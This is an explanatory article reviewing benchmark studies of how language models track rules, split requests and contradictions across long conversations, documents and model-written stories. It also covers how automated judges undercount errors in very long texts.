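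One of the ten abilities is contradiction resolution, detecting and reconciling incompatible statements made far apart in a conversation. In the wedding chat, the user might write in March that she has never met the florist, then mention in May that the florist showed her round the shop in February. If she later asks when she first met the florist, a good answer points out that her messages disagree.

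These are the scores on the shortest chats, as percentages of the available points, for models that had the chat itself in their context window:

| Model | Recalling a fact | Using an updated fact | Resolving a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.5 | 43.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27.3 | 27.5 | 1.2 |

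Poor retrieval can't easily explain the low contradiction scores in the last column. If Llama 4 Maverick found each of two conflicting statements about half the time, independently, it would find both about a quarter of the time, yet it earned 2.5% of the points. This calculation is rough because the scores include partial credit, but a second comparison supports the same conclusion. Tavakoli and colleagues also gave the models a memory system that combines a search of the old messages with recent messages and running notes. On chats of a million tokens, it raised scores for updated facts from 6–16% to 26–41%. Contradiction scores stayed below 5% on those chats, and they never exceeded 5.3% with any model, method or chat length.

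Most of the loss therefore seems to come after retrieval, though the scores don't show whether the models missed the conflicts or just didn't mention them. All four models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra are far better at plain retrieval. But OpenAI's retrieval test contains no contradictions, so it's weak evidence that models have improved as much at resolving them. The scores for ten-million-token chats deserve the least weight, because those chats were too long for any of the four models. Each model received only the most recent part that fitted, which may have left out one of the conflicting statements.

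Human raters gave the chats 4.57 out of 5 for realism, which is a rating of how the chats read. In BEAM, the plan determines how often the simulated users contradict themselves and how obvious the contradictions are, so the rating is not evidence of either in real conversations.

### Rules that a model can repeat but doesn't follow

A standing instruction should be easier to handle than a contradiction, since it stays the same for the whole chat. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models on such instructions with a set of dialogues called StateTrack-Bench. Each dialogue sets one rule, such as a word limit, a format, a persona, a fact to keep in mind or an if-then condition. The rule applies to a later request, which comes after several messages on related topics that don't repeat it. A reply passes only if it both follows the rule and fulfills the latest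 request, a standard Zhu and Yuan call strict joint retention.

Each model faced 125 tests, spread over turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all of them, five models passed between 90.4% and 98.4% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4%. The number of turns made little difference within this range. The average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12.

To find out whether the models had forgotten the rules, Zhu and Yuan copied the dialogue from each of the 79 failures up to, but not including, the failed request, then asked the model to list its active instructions. They did this on a separate branch, so the question couldn't remind the model of the rule before the scored reply. The model stated the rule correctly in 70 of the 79 cases (88.6%). Excluding Gemini, which accounts for 47 of the failures, the share is 27 of 32. In one example, GPT-5.4 has a rule against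 recommending any product above $50 and later suggests headphones that cost $349.

The 88.6% is less reliable than it looks, because replies that follow the rule but handle the request badly also count as failures. In another check, of 70 replies, Zhu and Yuan scored rule-following and handling of the request separately. Thirty replies failed, but only 13 of them broke the rule, and the model could state the rule in only three of those 13. The other ten came from Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely listed the rule in this check even when they were following it. Some of these omissions may be refusals. In one case, Claude obeyed the rule in its reply and declined to state it on the other branch.

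A further, cleaner check left out Gemini, ran for up to 50 turns and used a program to decide whether a reply broke the rule. At turn 50, the six remaining models broke the rule in 7 of 72 tests, and in all seven they could state it. Five of the seven failures involved counting something in the reply itself, so the difficulty may lie in counting while writing and have little to do with the length of the chat. The increase from turn 12, when the models broke the rule in 4 of 72 tests, was also small. Still, a model can recite a rule and break it, so a user who asks "do you remember what I said about the budget?" learns little about whether the next reply will respect it.

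Restating the rule helped. At turn 12, a reminder raised Gemini's score from 54.0% to 65.6% and Claude's from 88.0% to 92.0%. A more elaborate procedure raised the scores to 78.4% and 96.0%. It puts the rule before every message, rewords it as a condition that software can check, and has the model retry up to twice if a reply fails the check. Zhu and Yuan attribute about 62% of the recovered compliance to repeating the rule alone.

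Reminders can also cause errors if they are out of date. In 35 dialogues, the user changed or withdrew the rule partway through. Without a reminder, the models wrongly followed the old rule once. They followed it 26 times when the reminder still contained it, and never when the reminder was up to date. A pinned note that still gives the wedding date as 14 June after the date has changed would probably be worse than no note.

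### One request spread over several messages

In StateTrack-Bench, the model has the whole rule before anything depends on it. But people often begin with a vague request and fill in the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects the result.

The researchers took 600 complete requests from existing tests and split each into a series of short messages. One is a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting one at a time. A model that calculates the time before the user mentions the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

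GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which detail to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation. The tested model was not told that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the details ran out, so it could make several attempts, compared with one when it received the complete request.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about 20 documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each version of each request. Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces, and the average score was 39% lower than when it came complete. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fared no better than the rest.

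When the models got all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request across two messages was enough to make the results much less reliable.

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. If *S* is the set of scores from ten runs of the same request, then aptitude *A* is the 90th percentile of *S*, roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability *U* is the gap between good and bad runs:

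$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models are mostly still able to do the tasks, but that their success depends much more on luck.

The definitions of aptitude and unreliability somewhat favour this conclusion. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. On these, a request that a model solves in two to eight runs out of ten gets the maximum score for both aptitude and unreliability. A model whose success rate on every request fell from 100% to 30% would therefore show no loss of aptitude. The practical finding is sound, since the same conversation often turns out well on one run and badly on the next, but it doesn't follow that the models lose little ability.

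The most likely cause is that the model guesses early and keeps building on that guess. In the coding and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first proposed a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems on which models guess early may differ in other ways, but other observations support the same explanation. Successive answers grew longer, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete requests, perhaps because they still contained parts of abandoned guesses. In a seventh task, translation, each message added more sentences to translate and left the earlier ones valid, and the scores of the two models tested barely dropped.

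### Is the user's intent the problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores drop but dispute the diagnosis. They argue that guessing is a reasonable response to a vague request, because developers train models to be helpful and users dislike endless questions. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, so the model may take the next detail as approval of what it has done so far. They split the probability of a response *R* to a conversation *C* according to what the user might intend, *I*:

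$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\; P(I \mid C)$$

Liu and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to carry out a known task from its ability to work out which task the user has in mind. They argue that only the second ability suffers in a long conversation, and that larger models won't solve this because the conversation lacks the information needed to determine the user's intent.

Their remedy is a "mediator", a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for a second model to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete requests that had worked. On four of the original tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% with complete requests, 48.5% with split requests and 72.6% with split requests plus the mediator. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking averaged 94.7%, 60.8% and 81.9% in the same three conditions. Splitting requests therefore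 also lowers the scores of models from late 2025, including one that reasons before it answers.

The experiment can't establish the cause, because the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the model's earlier replies from what the answering model reads. Under one of the derived rules, the mediator must take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. If those responses were lowering the scores, removing them would raise the scores in the same way.

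Two results from the original experiment count against a pure mismatch of intent. By the last message the user has supplied every detail, so the information is no longer missing. Listing the user's messages as bullet points, with no attempt to interpret them, gave GPT-4o-mini 84.4% on the same four tasks, whereas the mediator gave it 73.9%. (The two figures come from separate experiments, but the scores for complete requests were almost identical, at 86.8% and 86.9%.) Laban and colleagues also tried restating all the details within the conversation, either once at the end or in every message:

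| Model | Complete request | Bulleted list | Split request | Split, restated at the end | Split, restated every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the last message restated everything than when it received the same information in the bulleted list alone. The user's intent is equally clear in both cases. The difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers.

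Liu and colleagues also cite a loss of about 60% across models of all sizes as evidence for a structural cause. This seems to be a misreading, since the models *kept* about 60% of their score.

Their point about the passive user is good, though. A person who reads "three hours" might reply that the snowballs are melting, but the simulated user never does, which makes the simulation harder than real life in that respect. Laban and colleagues believe it is easier overall, because their user states the goal at the start, eventually supplies every detail and never gives up in frustration. They cite an experiment in which hired participants had fully specified tasks to put to a chat model but conveyed the whole task only 34% of the time. Because the simulation has biases in both directions, the 39% drop can't be used to estimate how much worse models do for real users. It does show that splitting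 a request can ruin the answer even when the model ends up with every detail.

### Removing the model's own replies

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's own replies do the harm, by deleting them and keeping everything the user wrote. The test used 48 of the split maths problems. After the last message, GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its earlier replies in the context and 43 without them. Mistral-7B went from 3 to 17. Llama 4 Scout went from 41 to 46, which could be chance. Across all three models, the model succeeded only without its replies in 34 cases and only with them in five.

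Cautious early replies can evidently persist in the same way as wrong guesses. Each reply had to end with either an answer or a statement that more information was needed. Mistral-7B tended to keep giving the second ending after it had all the information, apparently because its earlier replies had ended that way.

Deleting the replies also shortens the context and moves the user's messages closer together, so Şenol claims only a net effect. The problems are short, and the models are small or dated. There is some support from real conversations, however. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues, from the same year, that a model's earlier replies can sometimes be left out without making the conversation worse.

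Şenol also ran 100-turn dialogues in which the model must track, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so harder questions can't explain a decline. When the model was given the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns. When a program replaced the history with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. This gain is an upper limit on what summaries can achieve, because a model writing its own summary could get the state wrong. An accurate list of the slots' contents had a similar effect in the operation logs of Guo and colleagues.

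The replies remained largely coherent while accuracy collapsed, and repeated replies to the same message became more alike. None of the quality measures Şenol tested gave a dependable early warning across models. A user who judges a long chat by how sensible and consistent the replies sound may therefore not notice that they have become inaccurate.

### Finding the wrong turn and repairing it

Deleting every reply, or starting a new chat, also throws away whatever the model got right. Morosini and colleagues developed Loci, a method that tries to find the particular misunderstanding and remove only that. It treats the model's understanding of a conversation as a series of filters on what the user might want. In their example, a user searching for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. That excludes the right flight, so every later proposal will be wrong.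 When the user rejects a proposal, it's clear that something went wrong but not where.

Loci considers each remaining option *x* as the possible truth and checks which filters would have to be wrong in that case. It gives each option a probability *b(x)*, which is lower the more filters the option violates. The probability that filter *i* is wrong is then the total probability of all the options it excludes:

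$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\bigl[1 - \ell_i(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if option *x* passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the recorded filters are "before 6 p.m.", "non-stop" and "under €200", and the user has rejected the only flight that passes all three. Of the four other flights, two violate only the time filter, one violates only the non-stop filter, and one violates both. If each filter has a 90% chance of being right and all the flights were equally likely at first, the time filter has a 68% probability of being wrong, the non-stop filter 36% and the price filter 0%. These probabilities can add up to more than 100% because several filters may be wrong at once.

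Loci deletes the most suspicious filter if, by these probabilities, it is very likely wrong. If the case is less clear, the assistant asks the user to confirm the filter. If no filter looks suspicious, the conversation continues.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, food, object or place. After a first wrong guess, the model needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges with Loci, 20.2 when it checked the filters with the user one by one, starting with the latest, and 41.8 when it started again from nothing. Laban and colleagues advise opening a new chat when a conversation goes badly, but they recommend bringing along a summary of all the requirements, so the last figure doesn't contradict their advice.

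Llama was poor at ranking which of its own interpretations were likely to be wrong. Recovery took much longer with its ranking than with Loci's, which shortened recovery by 41.1% on average. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misunderstanding may also distort the model's diagnosis of its error. If so, asking a model "where did you go wrong?" in the same chat is an unreliable way to correct it, at least with a model this small. Loci similarly helped a second 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, but the researchers tested no frontier model.

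The game is also much more controlled than a real chat. The list of possible answers is short and known in advance, every interpretation exists as an explicit filter, and the simulated user always confirms or denies a filter correctly. Most importantly, the user's goal never changes. If a bride rejected a schedule because she had just moved the wedding, Loci would search the earlier conversation for a misunderstanding that never happened.

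## Stories and documents: finding a contradiction when asked to look

The BEAM scores don't show whether models missed the contradictions or noticed them but didn't mention them. Asking a model directly whether a text contradicts itself removes that ambiguity. Users rarely ask this, so such tests measure what a model can find rather than what it would point out in a chat. Stories work well for these tests because readers expect them to be consistent, and researchers who plant an error know exactly where it is.

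### What counts as a continuity error

People call many things plot holes, including anachronisms and storylines that never get resolved. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, concentrate on continuity errors, which are statements that conflict with what the rest of the story establishes. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all statements that are true in the world of a story *f*, then a statement $\phi_e$ in that set is a continuity error when

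$$\text{isTrue}(f,\ \mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{isTrue}(f,\ \neg\phi_e)$$

A story contains a contradiction when the rest of the story implies that one of its statements, $\phi_e$, is false. For instance, Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in the leg in the next.

Both of Doyle's statements fit the definition because each implies that the other is false, so the definition identifies a conflict but not which statement is wrong. It also fails when a story has two unrelated errors. Removing one leaves the other in place, and because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, every sentence in the story would count as an error. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that contradictory stories cause this kind of problem and leave it to philosophers.

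Many errors depend on knowledge that the story never states. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to find out what his last word meant. This is a contradiction only if the viewer assumes that nobody hears the last word of someone who dies alone. Ahuja and colleagues therefore extend the definition of an error to include the reader's beliefs about the real world, following the philosopher David Lewis. Readers keep a belief unless the story gives them a reason to drop it. They can assume that Sherlock Holmes's London has the same street plan as the real one, but they can't assume that animals in a fairy tale are unable to talk.

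### Why comparing sentences two at a time fails

Ahuja and colleagues searched stories for contradictions by comparing every sentence with every other. They used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, which gets 91% right on a standard test of that skill. It reported an error in every story that had one, but also in more than nine out of ten stories that had none, and it located only 2% of the planted errors.

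Part of the problem is the number of sentence pairs. A story of 40 sentences has 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. If the checker wrongly reported a conflict in one pair out of 200, its chance of reporting no conflicts in a consistent story would be 0.995 to the power of 1,560, or about 0.04%.

The larger problem is that two sentences often don't contain enough information to show whether a story contradicts itself. In one fairy tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep and later chases a prince. Those statements seem contradictory unless the reader knows that the dragon's brothers woke him in between. A pair can also seem consistent when it isn't, as with Kane's death and the reporters' search. Contradictions depend on what the whole story implies, so the definition compares each statement with all the others together.

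### How the researchers planted the errors

The researchers wanted errors in real stories, but a model might have seen online discussions of famous plot holes during training. So they made new ones, mostly with GPT-4o:

1. Divide a story into three acts and list the facts that the first act establishes about the characters and the setting.
2. Pick a fact of moderate importance. Reversing a trivial one would change nothing later on, and reversing a central one would turn the story into nonsense.
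3. Rewrite the whole story as if the opposite were true.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Show a model the altered lines and ask whether they create a continuity error. Keep the story only if the model agrees in at least four of five attempts.
6. Have at least three people check the error, and keep the story if most of them accept it.

In one story, Old Man Eckert lives alone and never speaks of his own affairs. After he disappears, the villagers in the altered version trade theories based on the personal stories he had shared with them over the years.

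People accepted about 70% of the errors they reviewed. The resulting test, FlawedFictions, has 414 stories averaging 731 words, half with a planted error and half in their original form. A second set has 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, 97 of them with an error. The fifth step makes the test somewhat easier by removing errors that GPT-4o couldn't recognise even when shown the lines.

### Scores from spring 2025

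Accuracy measures how often a model correctly decides whether a story contains an error. For the localization score, the model also has to quote a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. If the story has no error, saying so earns full marks. A program that always answered "no error" would therefore score about 0.50 on both measures. For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English each judged part of a sample of 50 short stories.

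| | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: localization | Long stories: accuracy | Long stories: localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, with brief reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
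| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On short stories, the best model did as well as the students. On long ones, hardly any model did better than a program that always answers "no error", even though 4,000 words is only the length of a long magazine article.

The localization scores for long stories combine missed errors and false alarms. o1 located 12% of the planted errors and, based on the published precision and recall, raised a false alarm on about 9% of the error-free stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning located 47% of the planted errors but raised a false alarm on about 88% of the error-free stories. It scored much lower than o1, 0.29 against 0.53. GPT-4-turbo flagged almost nothing and still scored 0.52, more than any Claude model. An editor who planned to check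 every report by hand might well prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o1, because it located more of the planted errors.

Length probably explains only part of the drop. Among the short stories, scores fell as stories got longer for all 14 models the researchers checked, but the correlations were weak (between about −0.03 and −0.2). Unlike the short set, the long set consists entirely of fairy tales, and one of the researchers checked two-thirds of it alone.

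More reasoning helped little, except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score on short stories rose from 0.55 to 0.66 when it could reason first. The score of o1 barely changed with reasoning effort. On short stories, o3-mini wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning per story at its lowest setting and more than 5,000 at its highest. The higher setting raised the share of planted errors it located from 12% to 25%, but its false alarms also rose, from about 7% to 31%, and its localization score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. On long stories at the highest setting, it reported an error in most of the stories that had one and in even more of those that didn't. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong hypothesis and kept building on it, much as early guesses hurt models' answers in Laban and colleagues' tests with split requests.

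All these models are now old. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which uses FlawedFictions to train and test a new reasoning method, still quotes scores from the same generation of models. Results for newer models come from other tests and are considerably better.

### False alarms and oversights

Many of the models' false alarms came from assuming that characters were telling the truth. In a Norwegian tale, a traveller with a white bear stays at Halvor's house on Christmas Eve, and the bear chases away the trolls. A year later a troll asks whether Halvor still has his big cat, meaning the bear, and Halvor answers that she is under the stove with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error because the bear belonged to the traveller, but Halvor is bluffing, and the story depends on the bluff.

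Magic caused similar errors. In another tale, a talking dog called Kulloo promises before dying to save his master again, and later appears in court to do so. Claude objected that nothing supernatural in the story could explain the dog's return. Models also made mistakes about the number of people and the passage of time. In one story, a woman who has lost her husband and seven sons lives with her daughter and a young son, who comforts her at the end, but GPT-4o reported that all her sons were dead.

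People rarely made such mistakes and more often overlooked errors. The students caught 64% of the stories with errors and wrongly flagged about 12% of those without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 83% and wrongly flagged about 31%. Both had an accuracy of 0.76 but tended to make almost opposite kinds of mistakes, so a writer could reasonably use the model to find suspicious passages and a person to judge them.

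Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors in the stories. Ahuja and colleagues had people check 37 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reports of errors in unaltered stories, and most of the checkers agreed with the model in eight cases. For o3-mini, most agreed in four of 17. The researchers removed these stories before calculating the final scores, but other stories labeled error-free may still contain errors that nobody has found.

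They also tried a different set of error-free stories. GPT-4o took each story with a planted error and added context to explain the error away, as the dragon's brothers explain why he is awake. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored much lower when these stories replaced the originals. Nobody checked that the explanations worked, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been correct. Still, the task is close to what a chat model does when it has to tell an update from a contradiction.

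### Contradictions in documents

Fairy tales don't always follow ordinary logic, so models may do better on ordinary prose. In 2024 Li, Raheja and Kumar published ContraDoc, a set of documents in which one altered sentence creates a contradiction. For example, a woman donates a kidney to a stranger in one sentence and to a close friend in another. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused 449 of these documents along with 442 consistent ones. The documents average about 37 sentences.

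GPT-4o detected a contradiction in 76% of the inconsistent documents and quoted the altered sentence in 54%. It also reported a contradiction in 40% of the consistent documents. When the researchers asked it to review its answer and change it unless it was very confident, false alarms fell to 14% and detections to 67%. The same request reduced Llama 3.2 90B's detections from 62% to 27%. Asking for a review seems to make a model less likely to report a contradiction, which helps only if it was reporting too many.

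The most useful result for long conversations comes from documents with two contradictions, which Tan and colleagues made by joining pairs of inconsistent documents. They asked GPT-4o about each joined document several times and pooled the sentences it quoted. It detected that something was wrong in 88% of them but found both altered sentences in only 4.6%. Judging by their figures, it found exactly one in about 70%. With the same procedure, GPT-4o had found the altered sentence in 56% of the single documents, so it should have found both in about 31% of the joined ones if finding one sentence didn't affect its chance of finding the other.

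The model apparently stops after finding one contradiction. The instructions may encourage this, since the question is whether the document contains *any* self-contradictions, and one is enough to answer yes. For the single documents, Tan and colleagues also tried deleting the quoted sentences and asking again until the model found nothing more. This raised the share of altered sentences found from 54% to 63%, but the average number of quoted sentences rose from two to six. They tested only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, both from 2024, so current models may do much better.

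How hard a planted error is to find also depends on which model inserted it. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a test in which language models inserted errors into scientific papers. GPT-5's errors were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A test built with an older model may therefore become too easy for newer models even if they still can't reliably find subtle errors.

### Contradictions in dialogue

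*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 conversations, half of which contain a reply that contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. VISTA is also the name of the paper's method for checking a chat model's replies. The method splits each reply into claims, then has a model compare each claim with a reference document and a list of claims from earlier turns. In the standard form, this model sees the list but not the conversation.

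The researchers compared this with a version that also includes the conversation, and with simply asking a model to judge it. They report F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of reported contradictions that are real) and recall *R* (the share of real ones that get reported):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | List of claims only | List and conversation | Asked to judge directly |
|---|---|---|---|
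| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

GPT-5 improves greatly when it is given the conversation, but its low score without it is partly the result of careful reading. In one example, the two claims are that a speaker's brother lives out of town and that the speaker's brother lives in the city. From the claims alone, the speaker could have two brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that there is only one. A chat application that stores extracted facts instead of messages could lose contradictions in the same way.

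Llama's F1 of 67.0 in the last column is almost no evidence that it can detect contradictions. Half of the conversations contain one, so a program that reported a contradiction every time would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. Llama reported one almost every time. GPT-5 caught 87% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged only about 8% of the conversations without one.

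That is much better than any result on the fairy tales, and probably reflects real progress since early 2025. But the task is also narrower, because the conflict is always between two statements by the same speaker and there are no characters who bluff.

### Contradictions in stories that models write

Models also introduce contradictions into text they write themselves. Ahuja and colleagues had models summarise fairy tales, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for errors, with a second check of each suspected error. It flagged 31% of the original tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. These rates are rough because the detector makes mistakes. In the tale of the sleeping dragon, Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers who wake the dragon, so he is asleep and then chasing the prince. A summary can therefore create a contradiction by leaving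 something out, even if every sentence in it is true to the story. The same could happen when software summarises the older part of a chat.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini serves as the judge. It reads each story for five categories of error, with 19 subtypes, and must quote both passages of any contradiction it reports. Because longer stories offer more chances for error, Li and colleagues calculate the number of errors per 10,000 words, which they call consistency error density. For model *m* and story *i*, with *e* errors and *w* words, it is

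$$\text{CED}_{m,i} = \frac{e_{m,i}}{w_{m,i}/10{,}000}$$

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. A model's overall score is the average over its stories:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Average errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
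| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o fell short of the requested length and wrote only about a seventh as much as GPT-5. Dividing the number of errors by story length corrects for this difference.

The most common errors concerned factual details and the timeline. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. Some subtypes, such as shifts in tone or style, aren't contradictions in the sense used here, but they contributed little to most models' scores. Li and colleagues also found that errors tended to appear around the middle of a story and in passages where the model was less certain about the next word.

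The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length, though the correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.973) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478). These figures measure how closely errors follow length, not how quickly they accumulate. If errors grow in proportion to length, long stories have no more errors per page than short ones. A reader still meets more contradictions in a long story, and each new passage has more earlier text to conflict with.

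These results all depend on the judge. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared the ConStory-Bench judge with human readers on 36 stories. The readers confirmed five types of error. The judge found four of them, missed one and reported four others that the readers rejected. It therefore reported too many errors on these stories, although human readers also overlook errors, so some of the rejected reports might have been right.

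### Why a model judge undercounts in long texts

The judge's errors go the other way once stories reach the length of a novel. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge complete stories of different lengths, all written by an early version of their own writing system:

| Story length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
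|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

At the rate for 20,000-word stories, the longest stories would have had about 18 contradictions each, twice as many as the judge reported. Wan and Chen think the reported rate is lower because the judge can't list every contradiction in so much text, not because longer stories are more consistent. GPT-4o's failure to find both contradictions in the joined documents fits this explanation.

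To solve this, they keep the amount of text the judge has to check about the same. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words and tell the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The judge still reads everything before the marker as evidence. With this method and a stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the density of contradictions no longer fell steadily with length. In stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with the help of a running summary, it rose from 9.2 per 10,000 words at a length of 10,000 words to 11.8 at 100,000.

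These densities are far higher than those in the earlier ConStory-Bench table. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, got 8.0 for stories of about 10,000 words that it wrote in one go, about seventy times GPT-5's 0.113 in the earlier table. The two sets of scores can't be compared directly because the judge and its instructions are different, and because Wan and Chen count every reported contradiction, whereas the original scoring code counts each subtype at most once per story. Scores from this kind of test are only meaningful in comparison with others from the same judge.

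Even with a shorter stretch to check, the judge may not find the earlier half of a contradiction 90,000 words back. Wan and Chen tested this by inserting 120 pairs of explicitly contradictory statements into real stories, up to about 101,000 words apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 and put only one in the wrong category, and distance made no difference. This is the best result on finding contradictions in any of these studies, from a model released about a year after those in the FlawedFictions test.

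The inserted statements were conspicuous, however, so the result is little evidence about subtle contradictions. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements, and the judge reported a contradiction of the type being tested in six. It flagged 19 of the 24 for some error, mostly because the inserted text didn't match the story's style. The judge also listed a single inserted contradiction under about four subtypes on average, so a judge can miss many contradictions and still count one several times.

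A weaker judge did much worse in an earlier trial. It found 93% of the inserted contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. Some of the original undercounting may therefore have come from failing to detect contradictions, as well as from stopping before listing them all. Wan and Chen didn't test these two explanations against each other in the same model.

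Wan and Chen's own writing system keeps structured notes on each character, past events and unresolved promises, updates individual entries after every chapter, and can reread earlier chapters. They compared it with a system that rewrites a free-form summary after every chapter and sees only that summary. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the writer, the two had nearly the same number of contradictions per 10,000 words when stories were 10,000 words long (6.8 and 6.7), but at 100,000 words the system with structured notes had 7.2 and the one with the summary had 9.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference at 100,000 words was especially large for exact details. The system with structured notes mixed up names 0.19 times per 10,000 words, compared with 0.75 for the one with the summary, and gave conflicting descriptions of someone's appearance 0.65 times, compared with 1.32. Wan and Chen attribute this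 to the rewriting, because each new summary can paraphrase a detail that has to stay exactly the same.

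## Whether models report a contradiction they were not asked to find

GPT-5 found 87% of the contradictions in Lewis and colleagues' conversations, but the researchers had told it to look for them. A user who hasn't asked about contradictions learns of one only if the model mentions it.

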